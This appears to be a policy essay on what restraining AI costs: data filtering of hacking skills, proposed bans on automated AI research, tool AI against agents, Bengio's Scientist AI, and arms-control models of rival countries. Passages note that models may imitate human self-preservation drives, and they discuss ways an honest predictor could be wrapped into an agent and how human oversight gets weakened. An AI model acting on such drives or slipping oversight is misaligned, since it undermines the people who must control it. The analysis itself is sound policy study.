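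In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, and said it had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. It also reported how well the model could attack software with and without the removal, which developers rarely do. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had noticed this ability growing steadily while it trained the model to do other things. The ability came from security material in the general data and from security tasks among the model's practice exercises. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

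Its test used recently disclosed flaws in real software. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |

The score rose by 48 points from one model to the next and would have risen by 57 without the removal, so Moonshot prevented only about a sixth of the increase. The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, which may matter if the additional failures were the hardest and most dangerous tasks. But a model that succeeds at about four in five tasks is still very useful to an attacker.

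Removing the security material seems to have done little harm to the performance of Moonshot's model. On a test of programming agents, the released model scored 65.7 percent, almost level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4 and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2. On Moonshot's own test of long programming jobs, published on its Kimi site, it scored 61.2 percent, compared with about 56 for its predecessor. Neither result compares it with the version that kept the security material, so the removal may have lowered performance slightly. Still, the scores show that a company can remove the material and sell a competitive product.

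Moonshot aimed only to keep an open model from advancing the most powerful hacking abilities available, and it says that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been on sale for at least three months. On Moonshot's own test, the removal also put the model behind DeepSeek's instead of ahead of it. But each time the leading models improve, an open model can get better at hacking and still stay behind them. The Decoder reports in *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* that British government testers put the gap between open and closed models at four to seven months. They also warned that the growing hacking abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

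### Why biology is easier to separate than hacking

How much a developer gives up by limiting a dangerous ability depends on how separable that ability is, meaning how much of it the developer can remove without damaging useful abilities. Knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon appears in a small part of the scientific literature, and most people never need it. O'Brien and colleagues think this is why filtering it out of training data works. Other researchers who filtered out rude and hateful text got worse results, and some of their models became easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that models learn precise facts from a few documents but can pick up general tendencies from almost any training text.

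Hacking is more like a general tendency in this respect. To break into a program, an attacker has to understand code, notice where it behaves unexpectedly and work patiently through many failures. A programmer does the same to fix an ordinary bug, so a model can learn most of what it needs for hacking from data that contains nothing about attacks.

An invented example shows how separability affects the value lost when an ability is limited. Suppose a model is worth 100 to its legitimate users, and that its knowledge of weapons biology and its hacking skill each pose 10 units of danger. Removing the specialist biology lowers the model's value by 1 and eliminates 9 units of danger. Removing the specialist hacking material also lowers its value by 1 but eliminates only 1 unit of danger, which is close to the proportion Moonshot achieved. To eliminate another 8, the developer would also have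 to remove ordinary programming, which would lower the model's value by perhaps 49. The value lost per unit of danger removed is about 0.1 for biology, 1 for the first step on hacking, and 6 for the second.

Removing a model's hacking skills can also create danger. Defenders need to find flaws before attackers do, and they often have to show that a flaw is exploitable before anyone will fix it. Moonshot argues that an open model can help people check old software that rarely gets a security review. A limit makes software less safe if it hampers defenders more than attackers, who may use another model. Vaccine researchers and others defend against biological weapons too, but they are few and mostly work for institutions that a company can identify.

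When a company can't separate dangerous knowledge from useful knowledge, it can still control which users get access, provided it runs the model itself. O'Brien and colleagues suggest training a model without the dangerous material and then giving trusted users access to a database that contains it. Most people would lose nothing they wanted, and specialists would have to prove who they are. This approach would cost more for hacking, because the company would have to check many more legitimate users. It doesn't work for an open model, which anyone can run without permission.

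AI companies also have a commercial interest in refusing to help with biological weapons, because they have almost no customers for that help and a single attack could ruin them. Software security, however, is a large market, and a developer that gives up hacking skills entirely will lose business to one that keeps them.

The low cost of limiting AI's abilities in biology may therefore be a poor guide to the cost of restraining AI in general, just as the 1978 ban on CFC sprays was a poor guide to the cost of replacing refrigerants.

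### Proposals to ban automated AI research

AI companies increasingly use their models to design and train the next ones. If AI systems take over all of this work, each generation could build a better one faster than people can check it. In 2026, several members of Congress proposed to stop this process, called recursive self-improvement.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the broadest proposal in September. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would outlaw AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks and pause all advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written rules and begun to enforce them. A company that broke the law could lose its right to exist, and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years.

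The first in the bill's list of "precursor" traits is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in a libertarian magazine, explains that nobody could develop, own, fund or use a system with even one of these traits. When the sponsors announced the bill, they said that existing models could already automate such research. If they are right, the bill would ban models that companies sell today.

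In November Casar called for a "skinny bill" targeting only recursive self-improvement and said it might attract Republican votes in the next Congress. When an interviewer asked how it would work, he referred to the broader bill, which uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and doesn't define it. In September, Representative Ro Khanna had announced plans for a temporary ban, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026).

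The SAFE AI Act takes a more flexible approach. Two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, published an outline on 19 November and then a discussion draft. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft would let a government testing centre make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". The centre could also limit computing power and other inputs to developing a model, and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim concludes that the centre could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

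None of these proposals was law by 4 December 2026. The SAFE AI Act has only one Republican supporter. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, although the government could order emergency halts almost immediately.

Some of the people whose work a limit would slow have asked for something similar. In July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). The signers asked for the means to slow down, which commits them to much less than calling for a ban would.

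### Why a narrow ban could be expensive

AI researchers write code, run experiments, find mistakes and interpret results. Companies pay for AI that does the same things in other fields. Nobody could remove a model's ability to do AI research and keep the model useful for software engineering, so AI research is even harder to separate from a model's other abilities than hacking is.

The Sanders and Casar bill restricts what a model is able to do. Applied literally, it would deprive AI companies and their customers of the products that earn the companies most of their money today. A rule about what companies do in their own laboratories would be much less disruptive at first, because customers could keep the models they have. Its later effect would be slower improvement.

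Figures from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, allow a rough estimate of that slowdown. According to Reason, METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development.

If the earlier pace was 1 and the present pace is 2, AI accounts for between 0.5 and 1 of the increase. Without it, Anthropic would improve at a pace of between 1 and 1.5, which is 25 to 50 percent slower than now. Each year of a complete ban would then lose three to six months of progress. If a full year's delay costs the United States between $10 trillion and $16 trillion, as in the earlier illustration, each year of the ban would cost roughly $2.5 trillion to $8 trillion. This estimate treats one company's progress on one kind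 of task as typical of the whole industry. It also assumes that AI will never speed up research more than it does now, which probably makes the estimate too low. RAND's model also supports a higher estimate, since most of the extra growth it projects appears only where AI agents do nearly all the research.

A ban on fully automated research would only require people to remain involved, but it could still slow research considerably, depending on what they have to do. Suppose AI does research tasks 10 times as fast as people, and the law reserves a tenth of the work for people, who can't do their part at the same time as the AI. A project that used to take 100 days would then take 9 days of AI work and 10 days of human work, or 19 days in total. Research would be 5.3 times as fast as before, compared with 10 times as fast without the law. The table shows the same calculation for other cases.

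| Share of work reserved for people | Overall speed if AI is 10 times as fast | Overall speed if AI is 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 |

Requiring people to approve the main decisions might take up 1 percent of the work time and barely slow research today. Once AI did the rest of the work 100 times as fast, the same requirement would halve the speed of research. Companies would then press the government to weaken it, or would have people approve decisions without time to think about them.

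With biology, the lost benefit is a side effect of the method, and better filters and classifiers can reduce it. With AI research, companies would give up the very speed that the ban's supporters consider dangerous. A better-written rule could spare ordinary software tools and avoid needless paperwork, but it couldn't keep the speed and remove the danger that comes from it. The ban might still be worth its cost. By the earlier calculation, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth about $33 trillion to Americans, several times the estimated cost of a year's ban.

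Vague wording would make limits even more burdensome. The Sanders and Casar bill defines a precursor trait as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and Reason points out that its criminal penalties cover recklessness as well as deliberate violations. A manager who could go to prison for misjudging what counts would avoid some harmless work too. Regulators who can adjust a limit, as the SAFE AI Act proposes, could correct such problems. But they would need to see how companies use AI internally, which outsiders can't learn from the finished model. The draft would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models, including before internal use.

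The 18-month wait could also increase what companies lose from the limit. They will keep automating their research in the meantime, and they will hire and plan assuming they can continue. If AI went from 10 to 100 times as fast as people during the wait, a rule reserving a tenth of the work for people would reduce the possible speed by 91 percent instead of 47 percent.

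## Could safer kinds of AI replace the dangerous kind?

Limiting an AI ability is expensive when customers pay for it, as they do for writing software or doing research. Developers could instead offer a different kind of AI that supplies most of the same benefits with less danger. One proposal is AI that advises people without acting for them. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is designing a system that predicts and explains but has no goals of its own. The cheapest substitute may be the models already on sale, if companies stopped building stronger ones and customers learned to use the existing ones better. Bengio's system doesn't exist yet, and advisory AI and existing models would keep some of the danger.

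### AI that gives advice

Tool AI assists people with tasks and does not pursue goals on its own. Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave Google Maps as an example in 2011. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern quotes Karnofsky's comparison of tools and agents in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Both calculate which action would best achieve some aim, but a tool then displays that action, whereas an agent carries it out. If programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can turn an agent into a tool by leaving out the action.

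Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed a larger version in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that a collection of specialised services could provide everything people might want from a single superintelligent agent. One service might translate, another might design circuits and a third might test the designs, each with no aims beyond its own limited task. Some of these services would develop new AI, so a ban on automated AI research would rule out part of his substitute. Drexler didn't dismiss the danger from agents, and a sceptical forum post, *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, quotes him as calling its importance "assumed, not debated".

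The physicist Max Tegmark has campaigned for tool AI as an alternative to machines that replace people. His colleague Anthony Aguirre developed a policy for it in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Aguirre thinks the danger comes from combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy in one system. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins is very capable but narrow, and a chatbot can be general without acting by itself. He would regulate such systems lightly. For systems that combine all three properties, he proposes limits on computing power and strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it took reasonable care.

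Tool AI does well on price and readiness. Companies already sell models as chat assistants, and they can withhold a model's access to email, payments and other software. The companies that sell agents could also sell tools. Performance is a problem for some jobs. A tool can give a doctor a second opinion on a scan, but a company that wants old software rewritten overnight needs a system that does the work itself. In RAND's model, annual growth differed by an average of 3.8 percentage points between a world of tools and a world of agents.

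Some researchers would not count all of that growth as a loss. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, also favour tool-like systems over agents. They belong to a school of economics that doubts whether rich countries should pursue growth at all. Few governments share that doubt, so in practice tool AI has to compete on performance.

### Why customers might choose agents anyway

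Gwern's essay "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs", first published in 2016, predicts that tool AI will lose to agent AI. The word "want" is a joke about market pressure, and the argument doesn't depend on machines having desires. People want a task done, such as reaching a destination, and directions from a tool AI are only a means to that. Having a human approve each step also slows the work, in both financial trading and AI research.

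The overseer may also become less useful as the AI improves. In chess contests that allowed computer help, grandmasters at first chose the moves and used programs to catch blunders. From around 2007, according to Gwern, players increasingly lost because of human mistakes, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse.

Gwern also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools, not just more convenient. A program that can choose which data to study, how long to work on a question or which experiment to run next will learn more from the same effort. An agent can also perform like a tool by declining to act, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool.

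In this last argument, "action" has a very broad meaning. A program gains no power over the outside world by choosing which part of a picture to examine or by adjusting its own rate of learning. Developers can get many of the benefits Gwern describes without letting a program spend money or send messages. Much of a language model's ability also comes from predicting a fixed collection of text, before anyone trains it to act. This suggests that tools can perform well, but it also means that someone who has a good tool can turn it into an agent fairly easily.

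There are also many options between an AI that only advises and one that is fully autonomous. For example, a company can let an agent book flights but not transfer money. Gwern's examples come mostly from activities such as chess and trading, where results come quickly and everyone agrees on how to score them. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks like these and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of agents on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. People may remain useful for longer in open-ended work, although the same researchers expect AI to keep improving quickly.

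A simple rule shows when a company will pay for human approval:

chance of an error × share of errors the person catches × damage from an error > cost of the check.

Suppose having a person check the AI's work costs $5 a job and catches 80 percent of errors, and each error costs the company $500. If the AI gets 5 percent of jobs wrong, checking saves an average of $20 a job, so the company keeps the person. If the error rate falls to 0.5 percent, checking saves only $2 and the company stops. If each error also does $2,000 of damage to other people, the check is worth $10 to society even at the lower error rate, but the company still drops it unless it has to pay for that damage. Strict liability would make the company pay, but it works less well for a disaster so large that no company could pay for it.

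Gwern expected laws and the fear of rare disasters to slow the adoption of agents without removing the pressure to adopt them. The market in late 2026 looks much as he expected. Moonshot, Anthropic and OpenAI compete on tests of how well their models work as programming agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that AI companies build agents because users want them and they make business sense. But Patriquin (2026) reports in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* that large insurers have been reluctant to cover losses from AI. Andrew Forde, who leads AI research at KPMG Canada, told him that people use these systems without trusting them.

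Sales of agents are imperfect evidence that people want AI to act without their approval, because companies put their best models into agents. A better measure would be how often people who could approve each step choose not to. High sales also don't prove that a rule against the riskiest agents would be ruinous. A cost that no company would accept alone may be easy to pass on to customers once all its competitors face it too, as with replacing CFCs in refrigerators.

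### Bengio's Scientist AI

Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for work on the neural networks behind modern AI. In a 2025 paper, he and twelve colleagues argued that building general-purpose agents risks misuse and an irreversible loss of human control, according to a summary from LawZero, the nonprofit he founded that year. They proposed a system called Scientist AI, which would form theories about the world and use them to answer questions, stating how uncertain it is. It could speed up research and check the actions of other AI systems.

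*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the design in more detail. It traces much of the danger in current AI to how companies train it. A model that learns to imitate human writing may also imitate human drives, such as self-preservation. Companies then reward the model for answers that people like, which favours answers that influence people.

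Scientist AI would begin by sorting its training data into facts and claims. Measurements, proofs and computed results count as facts. Nearly everything else becomes a record of who said what. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that announces its product is safe. The data would record that the company said this on a certain date, and the system would have to estimate separately whether the product is safe.

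A neural network called the Predictor then learns to estimate how likely any statement is to be true, given all the evidence. It can answer immediately or first consider several possible explanations and average over them. For a mathematical conjecture, an explanation might be the sketch of a proof.

The developers never reward the Predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers. A system that forecasts bank failures shows why this matters, because a published forecast can start a run on a bank and cause the failure it predicted. If developers kept whichever version proved most accurate after publication, they could select one that causes failures. Bengio and colleagues would instead train the Predictor on a fixed set of past data, so that changing the world earns it no reward. It can still predict what its own answers would cause.

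Finally, an ordinary program decides what to release. Before it passes on an answer or allows an action, it uses the Predictor to estimate how much doing so would raise the chance of a specified harm, compared with doing nothing. It measures the increase in the natural logarithm of the odds. If the odds of harm are 1 to 1,000 without an answer and 1 to 100 with one, they rise tenfold, or by 2.3 on this scale. With a limit of 1, the program would withhold the answer.

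Bengio and colleagues also prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor despite these precautions:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *R* × *C*

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among all those that fit the data about equally well, before training favours any of them. *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If one in a billion Predictors is dangerous and training raises the share at most a thousandfold, the chance of getting a dangerous one is at most one in a million. They argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm would require many wrong answers that fit together, and that *C* is small because nothing in the training rewards harm. But they have not measured *R* or *C*, so the proof shows how the risk depends on these numbers but not how large the risk is.

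The proof also does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or agents that other people build around the Predictor. Someone could turn an honest Predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking which action is most likely to achieve a goal and then carrying out the answer. *Tools want to become agents* describes a similar problem. If people ask a tool AI for the best way to achieve something, the best plan may be to let the AI act for them, since it is the most capable resource they have.

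Scientist AI would probably perform well at forecasting, checking and suggesting hypotheses. It would be at a disadvantage in running a factory or a negotiation, where Gwern thinks learning from the results of one's actions is the least bad method available. How much computing it would need is unknown. Anthropic's weapons classifiers came to need little computing partly because a simple first check could pass most traffic. Predicting the consequences of an unfamiliar action is harder than recognising a question about pathogens, and weighing several explanations takes more computing than giving a single quick answer.

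Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from donors. In July 2026, about 40 people worked there, and LawZero had not yet decided what it would eventually sell, according to Patriquin. That month, Nvidia donated computing power to train and test core parts of Scientist AI (LawZero, 2026). In September, Canada and Germany promised up to 300 million Canadian dollars, according to LawZero.

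LawZero's results so far are designs, arguments and experiments on other developers' models. In one experiment, its researchers disturbed the internal calculations of existing language models, and the models could often identify the exact sentence affected. The 2026 design specifies what the sorting of facts and claims must achieve but includes no finished method for it. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's enthusiastic essay *How to keep AI in check?*.

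The first product will be a guardrail that blocks harmful actions by other companies' models, such as Claude and Gemini. It would make agents safer without replacing them. Frontier companies could buy it and keep their business, so they would have less reason to resist it than to resist tool AI. But a guardrail would reduce the losses from restraint only if governments trusted it enough to permit agents that they would otherwise ban.

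### Stopping at today's models

In a short forum post, *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, Charlie Guthmann (2026) asks how much of AI's benefit the world would lose each year if governments stopped companies from training stronger models but let everyone keep using the existing ones. He had seen no great analysis of the question. In his scenario, teams could still fine-tune a model (adapt it with a little extra training) using perhaps a hundredth of the computing that went into making it. They could also improve the software that connects it to other programs, run data centres more efficiently and reorganise their companies around it.

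Some existing forecasts give a rough, unintended estimate of what AI would be worth if progress had stopped at GPT-4. O'Neill and colleagues point out that the lowest forecasts of AI's economic effect cover only fairly recent models, such as GPT-4 from 2023, and leave out future ones. These forecasts predict that AI will add a few percent to GDP over a decade. Today's models can do far more than GPT-4, so stopping now should preserve a larger gain.

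How much the world would lose by forgoing stronger AI depends on whether the limits of current models or slow organisations are holding back the benefits. Kapoor and colleagues blame organisations, giving the example of new medicines, which have to pass years of clinical trials however quickly AI discovers them. Suppose finding a drug takes four years and testing it takes eight. An AI that found it instantly would save four years, but so would halving the length of the trials, which requires no stronger AI. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, Bostrom's estimate of the lives lost by delaying superintelligence would be too high, because even with superintelligence many patients would still be waiting for trials.

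Kapoor and colleagues argue for governments to reform institutions, not for a pause, and they criticise people who rely mainly on slowing AI for safety. But their view implies that stopping at today's models would cost little at first. Suppose that today's models would raise economic output by 10 percent if everyone used them fully, and that the economy has gained 2 percent so far. Each year it captures a tenth of the gain still available. If developers keep improving their models, the possible gain grows by 5 percentage points a year. The table shows the percentage gain in output.

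| Years from now | Models keep improving | Improvement stops for one year | Improvement stops for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 9.8 | 8.1 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 24.6 | 21.6 | 7.2 |

A permanent stop causes no loss in the first year, a loss of half a percentage point in the second, and one of more than 17 points by the tenth. Existing models are therefore a good substitute for a few years but a poor one for decades. If organisations adapted faster and captured half the available gain each year, the loss would be 2.5 points in the second year and 15 in the fifth.

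The evidence on how quickly people adopt AI is mixed. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that adoption trails invention by decades in uses where mistakes endanger people. Yet Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in one year. That growth came partly from better models and partly from customers finding more uses for AI, and only growth from new uses could continue if training stopped. Researchers could separate the two by giving some firms a fixed model for a year, giving similar firms every upgrade, and comparing their output.

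Existing models easily pass the tests of price and readiness, but frontier companies may struggle to profit from them. The best open models are only months behind the closed ones. If the leaders had to stop while others caught up, many companies could soon sell equally good AI, and competition would push prices down towards the cost of computing. Customers would gain, but Anthropic would still have to pay for the computing it ordered in expectation of growth. Unlike DuPont with its CFC substitutes, frontier companies would be replacing a scarce product with one that many competitors could sell.

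Today's models are also dangerous, since they can already help attackers break into software. Fine-tuning and better supporting software would make them more capable even after training stopped, so this kind of restraint slows the growth of the danger without ending it. The forum post *LLMs as a planning overhang* raises the worry that useful tool models would speed up dangerous agents once somebody built them. It also considers the conclusion that researchers should hurry to build agents before tools get too good, which would be wise only if early agents were weak enough for people to survive their mistakes.

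### Could a rule create its own substitutes?

The Montreal Protocol limited CFCs before firms had a replacement for every use, and Dugoua's patent counts suggest that the limits prompted much of the research still needed to find replacements. A rule on AI might likewise prompt research into safer kinds if it were binding but modest at first, if firms expected to profit from the safer product, and if that product did not carry the same danger. The AI industry in December 2026 only partly meets each condition.

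A modest first step could require an independent safety check before an agent makes a large payment or changes software that a hospital relies on. The permitted failure rate could then fall each year, as the CFC quotas did. The SAFE AI Act might come closest to this among the American proposals, none of which is law yet, because its regulators could adjust limits over time. Some companies already have safeguards against weapons requests, but these are more like the 1978 ban on CFC sprays, because they cover a small use and give nobody a reason to redesign the rest.

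A rule's effect also depends on what it limits. The Montreal Protocol restricted the chemicals that carried chlorine into the stratosphere, so a firm could comply only by releasing less of them. A cap on computing power restricts an ingredient of AI instead of the danger. If a cap halved the computing power available and led companies to train AI twice as efficiently, their systems would have the same dangerous abilities as before. A limit on harmful actions by AI would encourage better safeguards, but inspectors would find those actions much harder to count than tonnes of CFCs.

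The prospect of profit from safer AI is weak so far. Patriquin cites a market forecast that annual worldwide sales of AI trust, risk and security products will reach $21 billion by 2035. Anthropic alone took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Sam Ramadori, who runs LawZero, told Patriquin that his staff would celebrate if other models became so safe that nobody bought LawZero's product. That attitude suits a charity, but it leaves the safer product without a powerful company that would profit if governments required it, as DuPont hoped to with its CFC substitutes.

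Other companies might take that role. Nvidia can sell chips for a Predictor as easily as for an agent. Cohere, a Canadian AI company that LawZero sees as a possible partner, could benefit from a rule that larger rivals found harder to meet. Insurers could refuse to cover agents that lack a guardrail, which would give every developer a reason to buy one. Frontier companies could also charge more for guarded agents once their competitors had to offer them too. But if better safeguards persuade cautious customers to buy agents, more agents will be in use, which will offset some of the added safety.

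A rule could greatly increase research on safer AI by changing how large companies spend their money. One percent of the $895 billion that Anthropic has promised to spend would be about forty times what Canada and Germany have offered LawZero. New firms might also contribute, as they did with CFC substitutes. Anthropic set a small precedent within AI when it made its block on weapons requests much cheaper after committing to it, although it was improving a method that already worked.

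LawZero is at an earlier stage than the chemists were in 1987. The chemists had a list of promising molecules and could tell from a formula whether one contained chlorine. Even so, the HFCs they chose turned out to be strong greenhouse gases. Nobody can yet tell how dangerous a Predictor is by inspecting it. Even an honest one would answer a malicious user's questions unless another safeguard stopped it. A government that made Scientist AI compulsory before anyone had tested it at scale could commit industry to a flawed replacement, and the companies that had invested in it would then defend it.

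The products that LawZero plans to demonstrate in 2027 could supply some of the missing evidence. Testers could measure how much computing each check needs, how many harmful actions the guardrail stops, and how many harmless ones it blocks. They could also have attackers try to deceive it. Regulators would need those figures to set a first limit that companies could meet but that was strict enough to make them look for something better.

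## Does rivalry make cheap restraint expensive?

A limit on AI may be easy for companies to meet, yet it can put their country at a serious disadvantage if a rival country ignores it. The country could lose markets, military security or a say in how the world uses AI. Rivals can avoid this by both holding back, but each has to find out quickly if the other cheats.

### Two countries and one lead

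Suppose two rival countries are developing the same dangerous kind of AI. If both hold back, each gives up benefits worth 2. If only one holds back, it loses 20, because the other gets a lead and can use it to take markets or make threats. The danger disappears only if both hold back, which is worth 10 to each country, so joint restraint leaves each better off by 8. The table shows what one country gains or loses, compared with both continuing development.

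| This country's choice | Rival holds back | Rival carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 8 | −20 |
| Carry on, if a lead is worth 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Carry on, if a lead is worth 5 | 5 | 0 |

If a lead is worth 15, each country does better by carrying on, whatever the other does. This is a prisoners' dilemma like the one in Barrett's treaty model, except that a country that quits the agreement harms those that stay in it, as well as free-riding on their restraint.

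If a lead is worth only 5, each country prefers to hold back as long as the other does. But it has to be at least 87 percent sure that the other will, because it loses 20 if it holds back alone. If it would lose only 2, being 40 percent sure would be enough.

Monitoring can reduce the relative cost of restraint. Suppose the lead is worth 15, but inspectors would expose cheating so early that the cheater gained only 1.5 and the other country lost only 2. Each country would then hold back if it thought there was at least a one-in-four chance that the other would comply. When the Soviet Union broke the biological weapons treaty, the United States was less exposed because it had nuclear weapons. A country that fell behind in AI might have no such protection.

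### Why rivals refuse inspectors

Military rivals seldom agree to enough monitoring, even though two states that limited their weapons together could keep the same balance of power and save money. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) attribute this partly to fear of cheating and partly to the risks of inspection. A state can prove its honesty by letting inspectors in, but inspectors who check a military base for banned missiles also learn how to attack it.

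A workable deal therefore needs enough inspection to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather break the deal and use what it has learned. Using the earlier numbers, suppose a country that cheats gains 15 if it escapes detection and nothing if it is caught, while an honest country gains 8. Inspectors then have to catch at least 47 percent of cheats. If every 10 percentage points of detection also give the inspecting state military information worth 1, it will keep the deal until that information is worth 8, at 80 percent detection. Any detection rate between 47 and 80 percent therefore works. If the information is worth 2 for every 10 points, the upper limit falls to 40 percent, and no level of inspection works because deterring cheating still requires 47 percent.

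In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal is always possible if inspections reveal nothing else of military use, however tempting it is to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the other side learns of any cheating at once and can respond as well as it could have without a deal.

They find this trade-off in three periods of history. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured other countries, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces. Britain feared that inspections would expose its military weaknesses. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor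 without the other's help.

The arms races in these periods account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, which suggests that the problem is common. The figure doesn't measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused, since the rivals had other reasons to arm.

Inspections expose fewer unrelated secrets when the thing being checked is large, slow to build and far from other secret work. Inspectors can monitor the production of nuclear fuel by watching a few big plants, but to make sure nobody is turning the fuel into bombs, they might have to search many military bases. AI involves both kinds of inspection. Training a frontier model requires enormous data centres, but the finished model is a file that could be kept in a small building full of other secrets.

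### Why a shared catastrophe may deter nobody

A danger to everyone ought to make both rivals more careful. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the mental work people can, it may not. The model compares going first with coming second:

payoff for going first = *π*(1 − *S*)*V* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

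payoff for coming second = *πSV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

Here *π* is the chance that the AGI is safe, *V* is its value, and *S* is the share of that value the second-place country gets. *D* is the loss each country would suffer in a catastrophe, and *I* is the cost of building the AGI. The catastrophe term appears in both lines, so it cancels when a country compares them.

Suppose the AGI is worth 20 and has an 80 percent chance of being safe. A catastrophe would reduce each country's payoff by 100, building the AGI costs 4, and second place is worth nothing. The expected payoff is then 16 − 20 − 4 = −8 for going first and −20 for coming second. Both countries would be better off if nobody built it, but each would rather go first than second.

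With these numbers, a country will race for any AGI worth more than 5. It expects to come out ahead only if the AGI is worth more than 30, and the two countries together expect to gain only if it is worth more than 55. Tan calls the range between 5 and 30 the "suicide region". If the loss from the catastrophe were 200 instead of 100, the top of this range would rise to 55 and the bottom would stay at 5. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the range in which countries race at an expected loss.

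Worry about safety can even speed up the race. Suppose a country believes its own AGI has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 percent. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100, going first instead of letting the rival do so lowers the country's expected loss from 30 to 20, which gives it an extra reason to race. Tan sees this reasoning in the public statements of Anthropic's Dario Amodei and of Elon Musk, who both presented their companies as safer than the competition.

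The size of the catastrophe cancels out only because the model assumes somebody is about to deploy an AGI. If one country's restraint persuaded the other to wait, both would avoid the danger and its size would matter again. Tan contrasts this result with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which both sides choose before the race begins and mutual restraint becomes stable once the danger outweighs the advantage of going first, as in the example where a lead is worth 5. Tan's model explains why a race is hard to stop from inside, but it doesn't show that rivals cannot agree to stop it.

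Tan also finds that sharing the prize is one way to make waiting rational. In the example, if the second-place country were guaranteed 45 percent of the AGI's value, each country would wait until the AGI was worth 55. With an equal split, neither would have any reason to hurry.

Another way is to make a developer pay for deploying an unsafe AGI. The payment would have to be 200, twice each country's loss in a catastrophe, and Tan admits nobody could afford that when the catastrophe is global ruin. Tan therefore proposes that developers deposit money in advance and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. In Tan's equations, a developer pays the 200 only if the AGI turns out to be unsafe, which has a one-in-five chance here. A developer that deployed without a certificate would be certain to lose its deposit, so a deposit of 40 would have the same effect. Even that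 is two-fifths of a country's loss in a catastrophe, and there is no authority above the United States and China to collect it.

Reliable monitoring would also let the leader slow down while its rival was far behind. But a country that saw its rival about to win might rush out an unsafe system, so Tan recommends combining monitoring with a shared prize.

### How long would an early lead last?

If second place in AI were worth almost as much as first, nobody would need to race. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models two economies to find when an early lead would last. The leader starts with better AI, wider use of it and more hardware. The follower narrows the gap by imitating the leader, but the leader learns from using its AI and can invest its extra income in more hardware.

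If hardware is plentiful and AI does not improve itself, the gap widens when

learning from use × extra use that better AI brings > rate at which the technology gap fades × rate at which the gap in use fades.

If both gaps fade by about 20 percent a year, the right side is 0.04. If the two numbers on the left are each 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the rival catches up. If they are each 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the leader pulls further ahead.

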